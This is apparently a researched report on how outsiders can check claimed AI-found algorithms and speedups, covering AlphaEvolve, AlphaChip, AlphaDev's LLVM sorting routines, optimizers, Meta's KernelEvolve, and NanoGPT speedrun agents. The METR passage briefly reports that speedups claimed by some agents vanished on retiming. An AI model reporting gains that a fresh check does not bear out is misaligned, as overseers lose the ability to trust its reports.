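
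### How others confirmed the 48-multiplication scheme

Three days after the announcement, the programmer PhialsBasement (2025) began publishing *AlphaEvolveVerify*, test code for the scheme. In tests on random real and complex matrices, the scheme gave the right answers, apart from rounding errors of about 10⁻¹⁶. The programmer's version was slower than Strassen's method, but that doesn't contradict Google's claim, which was about the number of multiplications.

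Mathematicians could then improve the scheme without access to AlphaEvolve. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic removed the complex numbers by multiplying the matrices in the scheme by suitable invertible ones, which changes the coefficients but not the number of products. In *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices* (2026), they used the same kind of transformation to look for a version with smaller rounding errors. In one standard error bound, the factor for each level of nesting fell by a third, from 38.2 to 25.5. The University of Lille's *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm*, an entry in a public catalogue, lists the original scheme and its successors.

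Checking the coefficients can't settle whether AlphaEvolve was first. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* credits AlphaEvolve with the first such scheme over the complex numbers, but Dumas and colleagues mention in a footnote that someone had announced a similar result earlier, one that cannot be rewritten without complex numbers. Priority matters for the claim that AlphaEvolve ended a 56-year wait, but not for using the scheme.

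### What the open systems reproduced

Programmers also built open versions of AlphaEvolve from its published description. Asankhaya Sharma had released OpenEvolve by 2 June 2025, less than three weeks after the announcement, as Davis noted at the time. Sakana's ShinkaEvolve followed, and then a system from the Brazilian company Inter&Co, which Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *CODEEVOLVE*, compared with the other two. They gave all three systems the same small open model, the same budget and three runs per problem. These are the best results on four of the nine problems:

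| Problem (better direction) | AlphaEvolve, as reported | OpenEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | CodeEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 circles in a square (higher) | 2.63586 | 2.6245 | 2.6155 | 2.63598 |
| 32 circles in a square (higher) | 2.93794 | 2.9316 | 2.6947 | 2.93957 |
| 11 hexagons in a hexagon (lower) | 3.930 | 4.207 | 5.000 | 4.014 |
| Ratio of distances, 16 points (lower) | 12.889 | 12.940 | 13.116 | 12.903 |

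In these matched runs, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve didn't reach AlphaEvolve's reported score on any of the nine problems, and CodeEvolve reached it only on the two circle problems. With other settings and a choice of two sets of models, CodeEvolve matched or beat AlphaEvolve on five of the nine.

A system's failure in one of these runs is weak evidence against it. In Gideoni and colleagues' tests, which used Gemini models, ShinkaEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's score on the first problem. Assumpção and colleagues may also have known how to get better results from their own system.

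The successful runs didn't cost much. On the first circle problem, CodeEvolve passed AlphaEvolve's score after about 900 calls to the small open model, which cost roughly $6. With Gemini 2.5 it took about 400 calls and $35. The paper calls the difference a saving of about an order of magnitude, though $35 is only about six times $6. The improvement over AlphaEvolve was only 0.005%. Still, anyone who doubts that a search like this can produce good packings can now test it for a similar amount.

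Reproducing Google's mathematical results with an open system makes them easier to believe, but it doesn't verify the production figures. The best packing of 26 circles is the same everywhere, whereas the saving from a scheduling rule depends on Google's jobs, its machines and the rule it used before. If OpenEvolve produced the same seven-line scheduling rule that Google published, this would show that an open system can find the rule, but the share of Google's computing that the rule recovers could still be 0.1% or 2% instead of the reported 0.7%. If OpenEvolve found nothing useful, the 0.7% could still be right.

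### Machine-checked proofs

OpenAI used an unreleased model for its mathematics of autumn 2026, but this hardly matters for verifying much of the work, because the proofs are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A tool called Comparator checks that a proof establishes exactly the statement in a separate "challenge" file and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Lean runs a public leaderboard where anyone can submit solutions for Comparator to check automatically.

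A person still has to read the challenge file, because Lean can't check whether the file's definitions match their descriptions in the announcement. If the file counted additions and multiplications as zero operations, Lean would accept a proof that the Fourier transform takes no operations. Reading the file is much less work than reading the proof. Maier found the Fourier transform file short and readable. It counts one operation for each weighted sum of two earlier values, and its theorems match the ones in the paper. It doesn't include a further result about multiplying polynomials.

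The matrix multiplication files show why a Lean proof needs to be compared with the claim it supports. OpenAI's manuscript allows division, but the calculations in the Lean file can only add, subtract and multiply. This makes little difference to the 9/4 result because, as Maier explains, Strassen showed in 1973 that leaving out division doesn't change the exponent over infinite number systems. The manuscript also gives a lower bound on the multiplications and divisions needed at each matrix size, which Lean did not check.

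Within a day of the release, a blogger who writes as Ikesan rebuilt the Fourier transform proof on an Apple computer in about four hours. According to Maier, Ikesan found no gaps and no added axioms, and all 241 relevant definitions and other constants matched the challenge file. Ikesan also tested the check by changing the exponent in the statement to 1/3, and it rejected the altered version. The rebuild needed four small patches and used Lean's standard checker without Comparator's protected environment, which requires Linux. A reader who wants to rule out a bug in the checker could run the proof through an independently written one.

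Proofs without this kind of check are more likely to contain undetected errors. In October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts in algebraic geometry, none of which had been formalized in Lean, after someone found a sign error.

A Lean proof also verifies only the theorem. OpenAI published another collection of ten results with Lean proofs that anyone can check. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by noze, cites press reports that the computing for all ten cost about $2,000, not counting the model's training or the human work around it. Only OpenAI can check that figure or count the problems on which the same model made no progress.

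### The dispute over Google's chip layouts

The longest argument about a closed result began before AlphaEvolve. To lay out a chip, engineers place large blocks called macros, mostly memories, and millions of tiny logic cells. In June 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google published *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* in Nature. Their system used reinforcement learning to place the macros one at a time, and a conventional method then placed the cells in groups. The score was an estimate that combined wire length, wire crowding and cell density.

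The main idea was that the system could learn from earlier chips. The team pre-trained it on up to 20 blocks from Google's TPUs, then trained it further on the new block. They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts that matched or beat those of human experts in power, speed and area, and that Google had used it for its next TPU. The main comparison covered five TPU blocks, which are trade secrets.

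In early 2022, Google released the method's code as Circuit Training, but left out the TPU blocks and the pre-trained network and provided some parts only in compiled form. Other Google employees had meanwhile written a paper arguing that older methods did at least as well, and Google declined to publish it.

Andrew Kahng, a leading researcher in chip layout at the University of California, San Diego, wrote an approving commentary for Nature when the paper came out. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Chung-Kuan Cheng, Kahng and colleagues tried to reproduce the work by rebuilding the missing parts and testing the method on public chip designs. Simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes and keeps mostly the good ones, usually scored better. Human experts and a commercial tool from Cadence usually produced better finished layouts.

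The group also found that Circuit Training used cell positions from a commercial tool to group the cells, which the Nature paper hadn't mentioned. In the group's tests, replacing these with useless starting positions made the final wires longer. Google's team later replied that leaving the positions out made no difference in its own tests.

Igor Markov, another specialist in chip layout, went further in a 2023 critique, which *Communications of the ACM* published in revised form in November 2024. Drawing on both the San Diego results and the paper by Google's own employees, he argued that the Nature paper's evidence didn't support its claims because it covered few blocks, left out standard public benchmarks and lacked a proper comparison with commercial tools. By 2024 Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells such tools, as Google's team pointed out.

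Nature attached a warning to the paper in September 2023 while it investigated, and Kahng retracted the commentary. A year later Nature removed the warning and published an addendum with more detail about the method. Google released a network pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks and named the system AlphaChip.

In November 2024 Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean answered the critics in *That Chip Has Sailed*. They argued that the San Diego group had not run the method as published:

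- It had done no pre-training at all.
- It had used 26 processes to gather experience where the Nature team used 512, and 8 GPUs where they used 16.
- It had stopped training before the results levelled off.
- Its test chips used older manufacturing processes than Google's.

The point about pre-training is serious because a system meant to learn from earlier chips can't show what it has learned if it has never seen any. The 2023 study therefore doesn't refute the central claim. But the group could not have pre-trained on Google's blocks, because Google hadn't released them, and Google's own public example for Circuit Training also started from scratch. For an engineer choosing a layout method in 2023, the San Diego result was more useful, since that engineer didn't have Google's blocks or pre-trained network either.

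At the end of 2024, Nature had not retracted the paper, and the two sides still disagreed about what it had shown. Anyone with enough computing power can now test part of the dispute by running the released network and simulated annealing on the same public designs, with the same time and hardware.

Without Google's private data, outsiders also can't tell whether the best commercial tool or a well-tuned older method would have beaten AlphaChip on the five TPU blocks, whether those blocks were typical, or how much effort the human experts put into the layouts used for comparison. Google's continued use of AlphaChip doesn't settle these questions, because a company can use a good tool even when a better one exists.

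### What a company could release cheaply

A company can make a production claim much easier to check without opening its data centres. Four measures would help, and three of them would take an engineer little more than a few days.

For a scheduling rule, the company could publish the share of its computing that was stranded each week in each cluster, before and after the change, without revealing how many machines it has. Switching the rule on in a randomly chosen half of the clusters would be better, because demand may change at the same time as the rule. Suppose the stranded share in each of 40 clusters varies from week to week with a standard deviation of one percentage point. With 20 clusters on each rule, one week of data gives a 95% interval of about ±0.6 points around the difference, barely narrow enough to detect a gain of 0.7 points. Ten weeks would narrow it to about ±0.2 points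 if the weeks are independent.

The company could release a frozen baseline, meaning the old program exactly as it was on the day of the comparison, with its settings and a sample of realistic inputs. Outsiders could then tune it and see how much of the gain remains. The old program is usually less secret than the new one, since the company has just stopped using it. In the chip dispute, even one retired TPU block with its human layout would have given both sides something to test.

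An outside specialist could audit the claims, working with the private data under a confidentiality agreement and publishing only the method and the result. An audit costs more than the other measures, but it is the only one that could answer the remaining questions about the TPU blocks, by running AlphaChip, simulated annealing and a commercial tool on them with equal budgets. The auditor should be free to publish a disappointing result and shouldn't work for a company that sells one of the tools.

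Before switching to the new program, the company could register a plan stating what it will measure, for how long, and what gain it expects. If the plan is confidential, the company can publish a hash of it, a short code that reveals nothing about the text but changes if anyone edits the text. When the company later publishes the plan with the result, readers can see that it didn't pick the most flattering measure afterwards.

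## Using adoption and persistence as evidence

When a company releases no data or code, outsiders can still check whether anyone uses the result. Adding code to a shared library takes its maintainers' time, and bad code takes more of it later. In 2023, for example, LLVM's maintainers withdrew an optimization of the C++ sorting function from release 16. According to LLVM's change log, the new code could read memory outside a list if a user's program compared elements inconsistently. Those programs already broke the rules of C++, but the maintainers still had to deal with the consequences. Maintainers therefore have good reason to refuse a change unless they think the gain is worth the risk.

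### How much acceptance can show

If maintainers accept 60% of useful proposed changes and 10% of useless ones, an acceptance multiplies the odds that a change is useful by 6. If a change stays out, the odds fall only to 0.4/0.9, or 44%, of what they were, because nobody is willing to fit many useful changes into the existing code. Branchless sorting of short lists, for example, stayed out of LLVM for years after researchers published it.

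Adoption is weaker evidence of usefulness when a company adopts its own invention, especially if it also sells the system that produced it. If such a company deploys 90% of its useful results and, partly for show, 45% of its useless ones, then learning that it deployed a result only doubles the odds that the result is useful. These percentages are invented, but the strength of the evidence depends only on their ratio.

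Acceptance is also weak evidence of the size of a gain. A maintainer may accept a short, safe change that improves performance by 1% and reject one that improves it by 20% because nobody else could maintain the code.

### AlphaDev's routines under review

Gelmi submitted AlphaDev's sorting routines to LLVM on 24 January 2022. The patch entered the library on 8 April, after reviewers had found several cases in which it didn't help.

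A branchless routine depends on conditional moves, which copy a value only if a condition holds, but the compiler doesn't always produce these instructions. Nikolas Klauser, a reviewer, suggested extending the routines to a more complicated data type. Gelmi tried this and found almost no difference on an Intel chip, but a slowdown of about 14% on an ARM chip for lists of four or five elements. The final patch covered only ordinary numbers.

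Users can also supply their own rule for which of two elements comes first, called a comparator. On average, AlphaDev's routines call the comparator more often than the old ones. That hardly matters if the comparator only checks whether one number is smaller than another, but it could slow down a sort with a slow comparator. Louis Dionne, whose approval the patch needed, suggested using the routines only with simple comparators. He called the patch a "no-brainer" after Gelmi's team made that change.

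Klauser had also noticed poor results for lists of four, which Gelmi attributed to lists in a fixed order. The benchmark sorted the same order repeatedly, so the processor could predict the old code's branches. Results for random lists of four were very good. Gelmi was probably right that such repetition is rare in practice.

The library's tests used to check only that the output was in order, so a broken program could pass by filling the list with copies of one number. Gelmi added a check that the output contained the same elements as the input.

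The merge therefore shows that competent people examined the code closely and considered it safe. It doesn't independently confirm the speedups, because the reviewers relied on DeepMind's benchmarks. Mankowitz and colleagues point out that several million people use the library, but many of them may rarely sort the short lists of numbers that benefit most.

### Sixteen months without the routines

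The library later stopped using AlphaDev's routines for its most common sorts, apparently by accident. It uses them only if a test identifies the comparator as simple, and that test failed when the sorting code passed a copy of the comparator instead of a reference to it.

On 1 February 2023, *Forward ranges::sort to instantiations in the dylib* (Klauser, 2023) reorganized the sorting code, and some of the new code gave the test the wrong form. By 7 June, the day Google DeepMind announced AlphaDev, the default sort for every ordinary number type had the same mismatch after a further clean-up, *Refactor __less* (Klauser, 2023). The source code implies that these sorts went back to the old routines with branches. People who already had a released version of the library kept the fast routines until they upgraded.

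Klauser replaced the faulty test in August 2024 during another clean-up. The new test also switched on a second optimization that depended on it, a branch-free way of splitting long lists. In the discussion of the change, *Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit* (2024), Di Bella reported slowdowns of about 20% on small collections, such as those with 300 elements or fewer. Kornienko put the slowdown at 5% to 25%, depending on the platform. Lists of more than 5,000 elements sorted 1.3 to 2 times as fast, but Kornienko called this "irrelevant to us" because the production code sorted shorter ones. eaeltsin wanted a quick decision because the uncertainty was blocking internal releases. Dionne reverted the change on 20 September.

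A month later Kutenin, a Google engineer who had helped develop the new splitting method, explained that the August change was correct and had fixed a fault dating from February 2023. The slowdown for 200 to 300 elements did occur with floating-point numbers, but Kutenin found no problem with integers in tests on lists of under 100. On 30 October Klauser (2024) restored the change in *Reapply "Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit"*, judging it desirable overall because it also made large sorts faster.

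The development version's default number sorts seem to have lacked AlphaDev's routines for about 16 months in total. This is an inference from the code, since Klauser and Kutenin discuss the fault but don't mention those routines. The 2024 timings can't be used to separate the effects of the two optimizations, because both were restored at the same time.

A regular timing test on random lists of five numbers could have revealed the loss, because the old routine takes more than three times as long on those lists.

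The routines are in use again. A copy of LLVM's source code from May 2026 contains all three under new names, and in LLVM's code for the default number sorts, the comparator now passes the test. Four years in such a widely used library is good evidence that the routines are correct and do little harm, but weaker evidence that they do much good, since the library went without them for 16 months and hardly anyone seems to have noticed.

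### A machine-found optimizer and a human-designed one

Everyone who trains a neural network has to choose an optimizer, so adoption is a useful way to compare Lion, which an automated search found, with Muon, which Keller Jordan and other researchers designed in 2024. For each weight matrix, Muon averages the gradient over recent steps, then adjusts the result so that the update is about equally strong in every direction instead of being dominated by a few.

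Companies adopted Lion early. Its developers reported that Google was using it for a model that predicts clicks on search advertisements, and in 2023 MosaicML used it to train MPT-7B, an open language model with about 7 billion weights.

Companies have used Muon to train much larger language models. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a version of it to train Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights, on 15.5 trillion tokens. Z.ai, a competitor, used Muon for GLM-4.5, which has 355 billion weights. Many companies don't disclose their optimizers, so Lion may have large users that outsiders don't know about.

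Moonshot had to modify Muon before adopting it, because some attention scores grew so large in big runs that they threatened to make training unstable. The team added a step that shrinks the weights producing these scores whenever the scores exceed a limit. A company without people able to diagnose the problem might have given up on Muon, and its decision would have been weak evidence about the method's potential.

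The pattern of adoption agrees with the controlled tests, in which Muon did slightly better than Lion. But Kimi K2 doesn't show how much compute Muon saved. To measure that, Moonshot would have had to train a second model of the same size with a well-tuned AdamW.

### KernelEvolve at Meta

*KernelEvolve* (2025) describes one of the largest reported deployments of AI-written kernels. Meta uses the system to search for faster kernels for its ad-ranking models, which make hundreds of trillions of predictions a day. The system also looks up stored notes about each chip, because language models have not been trained on code for Meta's own MTIA chips.

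Meta reports speedups of up to 17× over PyTorch in production uses, and says that developing a kernel now takes hours instead of weeks. The 17× figure is a best case for kernels, so it doesn't show how many servers Meta saves. The deployment is more convincing, because some of the models that use the kernels must return results in under a tenth of a second, and Meta would lose advertising revenue if the kernels often failed.

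Some kernels are valuable because they let a chip run an operation it otherwise couldn't. Meta's advertising models use more than 200 kinds of operation to prepare their input data. If a chip lacks a kernel for even one of them, Meta may have to prepare the data on separate CPU servers, which adds 10 to 20 milliseconds of network delay. A working kernel can remove that delay, even if an expert could have written a faster one.

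The system also produced correct kernels for 160 PyTorch operations on three kinds of chip, or 480 combinations. Meta estimates that an expert needs two to eight weeks to optimize a kernel for one platform. At that rate, 480 kernels would take one person 18 to 74 years. Many of the operations are probably too simple to need two weeks, so the labour saved is likely to be less. However, few companies would assign engineers to all of them.

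### A scale of evidence

Adoption has several stages, and each one answers a different doubt.

| Stage | What it adds | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | The developer has made a public claim | The baseline, the measure and the setting |
| Released | Outsiders can test it | Whether the release is complete and runs on current software |
| Merged | Someone responsible for the code accepted it | Who reviewed it, whose timings they used and what they restricted |
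| On by default | Users get it without asking | Which inputs and machines qualify, and whether the code really runs |
| Still in use after a year | It has survived upgrades | The change log, any reversals and a fresh timing |
| Copied by competitors | People with no stake in its reputation pay to use it | Whether they tested it themselves and what they changed |

The stages don't always come in this order. LLVM merged AlphaDev's routines 14 months before DeepMind announced them. According to the public record, Muon has reached the last stage. KernelEvolve is in production, but Meta both develops and uses it, so that deployment has no independent reviewer comparable to Dionne.

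The rate at which maintainers merge coding agents' performance changes is much more informative about the agents' usefulness if it comes with two other figures. These are the share of changes for which someone measured the speed before and after, and the share that maintainers later reversed. A count of merges alone would have included AlphaDev's patch as a success throughout the 16 months when the default sorts didn't use it. It would also have to record Klauser's clean-up as merged, reversed and merged again within about two months.

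An engineer can check that code is "on by default" by running a profiler, which records the functions a program spends its time in, or by timing a case in which the new code should make a large difference. Finding the code in the source is not enough. Repeating the check after each upgrade would also catch accidents like the one in LLVM.

### How soon a gain can expire

How long a private kernel stays ahead of public software depends partly on how fast that software improves. Oliaro and colleagues run a daily job that tracks the production software they use as baselines. Over the four months before they fixed the versions for their tests, performance drifted by 1% to 9% for the median model.

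Suppose this drift consists entirely of improvements, continues at the same rate d every four months, and comes from speeding up the same work that a company's private kernel speeds up. If the private kernel makes the whole system S times as fast as the old baseline, its lead lasts

t = 4 · ln S / ln(1 + d) months

| End-to-end speedup | Lead at 1% drift | Lead at 9% drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1.02× | 8 months | 1 month |
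| 1.10× | 38 months | 4 months |
| 1.25× | 90 months | 10 months |

A 2% gain could therefore disappear before a company has finished testing it. This estimate is too pessimistic if the public software improves elsewhere, because the company can then upgrade and still keep its own kernel. It is too optimistic if a single new release replaces the part that the kernel improved.

A better method can also make an earlier improvement irrelevant. *Update the release notes for LLVM 20* (De Wever, 2025) lists an improvement of up to 10 times for `stable_sort`, a relative of the function that contains AlphaDev's routines. The improvement comes from radix sort, which sorts whole numbers digit by digit and is older than electronic computers. If LLVM ever used radix sort in its ordinary sort too, AlphaDev's routines would be used much less.

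New chips also limit how long an improvement stays useful. Meta expects a new generation of hardware every 12 to 18 months, and existing kernels then need redesigning to use its new features. When Nvidia moved from its Ampere chips to Hopper, for example, it added a separate unit for moving blocks of data and a new way of grouping threads, the parallel strands of a GPU program. A 1.25× lead that could last 90 months against slowly improving software may therefore last only a year or so. AlphaDev's routines are less exposed to hardware changes because they use conditional moves, which Intel's processors have had since 1995.

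How long a particular kernel stays in use matters less than whether the company reruns the search when the next chip arrives and whether the new kernels beat the software available by then.

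## Comparing the gain with human-driven algorithmic progress

Researchers make AI cheaper every year without automated search, so a gain worth millions of dollars can equal only a few days of normal progress. The comparison requires the usual rate of algorithmic progress and a way to convert a speedup into time at that rate.

### How fast training gets cheaper

The most quoted rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. Using more than 200 test results from models of 2012 to 2023, the paper estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed performance halved about every 8 months, with an original 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Halving every 8 months is a factor of 2^(12/8), or 2.83, per year, which people usually round to 3×.

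Newer estimates are mostly higher and very uncertain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho lists central estimates from 3× to about 20× a year. The 95% interval for the original 3× estimate now runs from 1.5× to 64×. Ho's own guess is about 10×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, and includes post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an even higher estimate.

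The estimates vary so much because they rely on released models, and outsiders often have to guess how much compute those models used. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, that pair implies that algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, per year.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Patel and Han, 2026) reports a much lower figure from an experiment. Patel and Han trained small models with each year's public recipe and each year's public text from 2019 to 2025. Better recipes reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.24 a year, better text by 1.51, and both together by 1.57. Patel and Han give several reasons why this is below 3×, including that some improvements only help large models and that the experiment left out synthetic data.

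### Two changes behind most of the progress

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the individual innovations behind the 3×. They removed modern components from a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and measured how much more compute it needed. Most components reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 2.

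They also compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from about 8× to 29× as the target error fell. Extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets, all the changes together gave a gain of 3,360×, or about 2.1× a year. The switch to transformers contributed 352×, and training smaller models on more data for the same compute (the "Chinchilla" rule) contributed 3.7×. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the total.

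The extrapolation spans a factor of more than 100,000, from LSTM runs that used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations to the 2023 budget. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has favoured large models but suggests another reason. Researchers may have developed algorithms that suit large budgets because budgets were growing, and might have found different ones if budgets had not grown.

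If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the rate of algorithmic progress varies by developer, and a university group training small models has seen far less progress than a company at the frontier. The rate also depends on the baseline. For a series of increasingly large transformers that share one fixed 2× improvement, measured progress is 63% a year against LSTMs and zero against ordinary transformers.

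### Converting a speedup into time

If progress multiplies efficiency by R each year, it multiplies it by R^t in t years. A gain of factor g is therefore worth

t = ln g / ln R years

AlphaEvolve's 1% saving in Gemini's training time is a gain of 1/0.99, or about 1.01×. If human-driven algorithmic progress is 3× a year, that equals 0.0091 years of progress, or about three days. At the same rate, the 1.25× speedup that the best set of agent-written kernels achieved in complete models equals about two and a half months. The table also shows a low rate, from Patel and Han's experiment, and a high rate, from Ho's guess.

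| Gain | R = 1.57 | R = 3 | R = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% less time (1.01×) | 8 days | 3 days | 2 days |
| 10% less time (1.11×) | 85 days | 35 days | 17 days |
| 1.25× | 5.9 months | 2.4 months | 1.2 months |
| 2× | 18 months | 7.6 months | 3.6 months |

The formula assumes that the gain adds to what people would have found anyway and applies to the whole workload. Putting in AlphaEvolve's 23% kernel speedup would give 69 days instead of three. The 1.25× figure has a similar problem, because it averages over many kinds of model and the language models stayed within 6% of production speed. A factor of 1.06 corresponds to 19 days.

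The comparison also mixes units, because the 3× annual rate counts the operations needed to train a model, while a faster kernel does the same operations in less time. A kernel gain therefore doesn't appear in that rate, and "three days" means only that the saving is as large as that from three days of ordinary progress. The 1.25× gain is for running models rather than training them, but *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that algorithmic progress for running them is also about 3× a year.

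### Classical algorithms improve in jumps

For algorithms outside AI, Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, collected 113 families from 57 textbooks. A family contains all the exact algorithms for one problem, and a new algorithm counts as an improvement only if it lowers the growth rate of the worst-case running time. Nearly half the families improved little or not at all, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, usually because someone replaced an exponential method with a polynomial one.

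The median algorithm family improved by 6% a year for inputs of a thousand items, 15% for a million and 28% for a billion. At the 15% rate (R = 1.15), a 1.25× speedup equals 1.6 years of progress, far more than the same speedup would in language models.

That figure may mislead, though, because the average family has had only 1.44 improvements since its first algorithm, over decades. Most years see no improvement, and then a single paper may improve on the best algorithm by a factor of a thousand. Where a family has reached its theoretical limit, as comparison sorting has, R is 1 and ln R is zero, so the formula is undefined. A new classical algorithm is better compared with the most recent improvement in its own family.

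Sherry and Thompson also checked whether algorithms with better growth rates had larger constant factors. In the 65% of algorithm families where they could reconstruct the step counts, the constants had not systematically grown. They name fast matrix multiplication as an important exception, and many of the asymptotic records of autumn 2026 look like exceptions too.

### Human and AI records on NanoGPT

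The NanoGPT speedrun offers a more direct comparison, because people and AI systems work on the same task. Contestants try to train a small language model with 124 million weights as fast as possible to a fixed error on eight H100 GPUs. In an analysis published in April 2026, METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors since May 2024. Together, these records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31× speedup.

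Much of this progress came from catching up with published research. METR attributes 6.7× to ideas that contestants imported directly, 3.0× to ideas they adapted and 1.6× to ideas they invented, the best known of which is the Muon optimizer. One record came mostly from switching to FlexAttention, a newly released PyTorch tool, which gave a 30% speedup.

Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. One agent merged several steps of the error calculation into one kernel, and another improved a kernel's memory access. A third adjusted the distributed training and some connections between layers. The fourth, Station, changed the learning-rate schedule and discovered that compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months. METR rates none of the four as a deep idea but says they look much like recent human records. It is also unclear how many failed attempts came before them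 or how much the human partners contributed.

In June, Wang (2026) reported a later AI-made record that cut the time by 3%, from 79.7 seconds to 77.34. For comparison, *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 earlier changes, mostly by people, with estimated savings totaling 28 seconds. A 20% cut is a 1.25× speedup, so the contestants took about as long to achieve it as expected at the 3× rate.

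One of those changes, which saved about 3 seconds, was FlashAttention-3. The FlashAttention kernels compute attention in blocks so that they never have to store the large table of intermediate results in the GPU's main memory. If attention takes a tenth of a job's time, the 1.18× speedup that Nvidia's AVO agent achieved over FlashAttention-4 saves 1.5% of the total time, equivalent to about five days of progress at 3× a year. This is a good result against a very strong baseline, but humans came up with the original idea of working in blocks.

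Speedrun gains don't always carry over to larger models. In the speedrun's optimizer track, which counts training steps instead of seconds, Wen and colleagues list 5,625 steps for AdamW and 3,325 for Muon, a factor of 1.7. In their own tests on models with 1.2 billion weights, Muon's advantage was only about 1.1×. The speedrun's AdamW entry was a single run, while its Muon entry was tuned, so scale may not explain the whole difference.

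### Karpathy's automated runs on nanochat

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let a coding agent work on nanochat, a small open-source program for training a chatbot. According to Fortune (2026), the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that the agent worked on a 12-layer model and that the changes also improved a 24-layer one. The time needed to match the quality of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, a speedup of 1.12×. If human-driven algorithmic progress speeds up training by 3× a year, it would produce the same gain in 38 days.

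Karpathy then told the agent to look for ideas in the NanoGPT speedrun. He reported on Hacker News that this second round cut the time to 1.65 hours. Together, the two rounds gave a 1.22× speedup, equivalent to a little over two months of human-driven algorithmic progress.

People had made faster progress on the same program just before. nanochat's *Time-to-GPT-2 Leaderboard* starts at 3.04 hours on 29 January and reaches 2.76 a week later, through lower-precision arithmetic and larger batches. According to RepoPilot's summary of the list, the next entry switched to a different training dataset. That switch must account for the fall from 2.76 hours to 2.02, a 1.37× speedup that exceeds both automated rounds combined. This fits Patel and Han's finding that better data contributed more than better recipes. Improvements are also easier to find on a two-month-old leaderboard than on one that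 many people have worked on for two years.

One commenter in the Hacker News discussion objected that a conventional tuner would have found most of the agent's changes much faster. Karpathy replied that the second round had also produced changes to the network's architecture. One architecture change that helped, the "smear gate", seems to be the smear module already on the speedrun's list, so the agent deserves credit for making it work in a new program but not for the idea.

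### Laboratories' tests on small training tasks

AI companies also measure how much their models can speed up small training programs. According to Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, Anthropic's test uses a CPU and OpenAI's uses the NanoGPT speedrun on a single H100 for less than a day. A large speedup can be misleading unless the company states how well optimized the starting program was and how long a skilled person would need to achieve the same gain.

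The speedrun's history shows why the starting point matters. Contestants made the original 45-minute program 31 times as fast, with a factor of 20 coming from existing ideas, which a frontier company may already use, and a factor of 1.6 from new ones. At a rate of 3× a year, a model that achieved the same speedup would appear to have made 3.1 years of progress, but the new ideas are worth only about five months.

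Based on interviews with two frequent contributors, METR (2026) estimated in July that improving the current speedrun record by 1% takes a person about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. METR warns that the true figure could be much higher or lower. Early in the speedrun, a person could get a 30% improvement by switching to a new library, so an hour of work improves an unoptimized program far more than an optimized one.

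METR then let agents work on a record from March 2026 and calculated an "expenditure horizon", the amount a person would need to spend to match the agent's gain. It was between $0 and $3,000, although METR had spent more than $10,000. A horizon of $3,000 corresponds to a gain of about 1.2%. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR timed the programs again, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements. METR admits that its setup wasted money on experiments, though it doubts that a better one would have raised the largest gains much.

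These results are already dated. Prime Intellect later tested 18 models on the optimizer track, without internet access, starting from a program that needed 3,290 steps. Opus 4.8 reduced this to 3,018 steps, and the newer Claude Fable 5 reduced it to 2,726, about twice the improvement. In less than nine days, Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap between the starting program and the human record of 2,600 steps, although none of the models found a fundamentally new method.

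### When searches run by the hundred

Comparing one AI find with a year of human progress may seem unfair, since a company can run hundreds of searches at once. Three days of progress per find would then add up quickly. The number of finds needed to match a year of progress is

n = ln R / ln g

If each discovery saves 1%, matching a year of human-driven progress would take 109 discoveries at a rate of 3× a year, 45 at 1.57× and 229 at 10×. At the 3× rate, a company that made about two such discoveries a week, all on the same workload, would double the pace of progress.

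Running the same search again mostly finds the same things. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) points out that a second copy of an idea is worth almost nothing. More researchers help only if they can divide the work into different tasks and combine the results. Copies of one model also share its biases, so they tend to try similar things.

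Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) supports this. Its agents made about 10,000 training runs over two weeks in May, using 14,000 GPU-hours. Their best result was 2,930 steps, only 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. In a later test, almost every model found the same winning ideas, and the models differed in how carefully they ran and interpreted their experiments.

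The length of the search also mattered. Fable 5's best run was at 3,010 steps after a day and took another week to reach 2,726. Many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones, so a hundred one-day searches can't simply replace a long one. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the NanoGPT task for a fixed time to see when extra agents stop helping.

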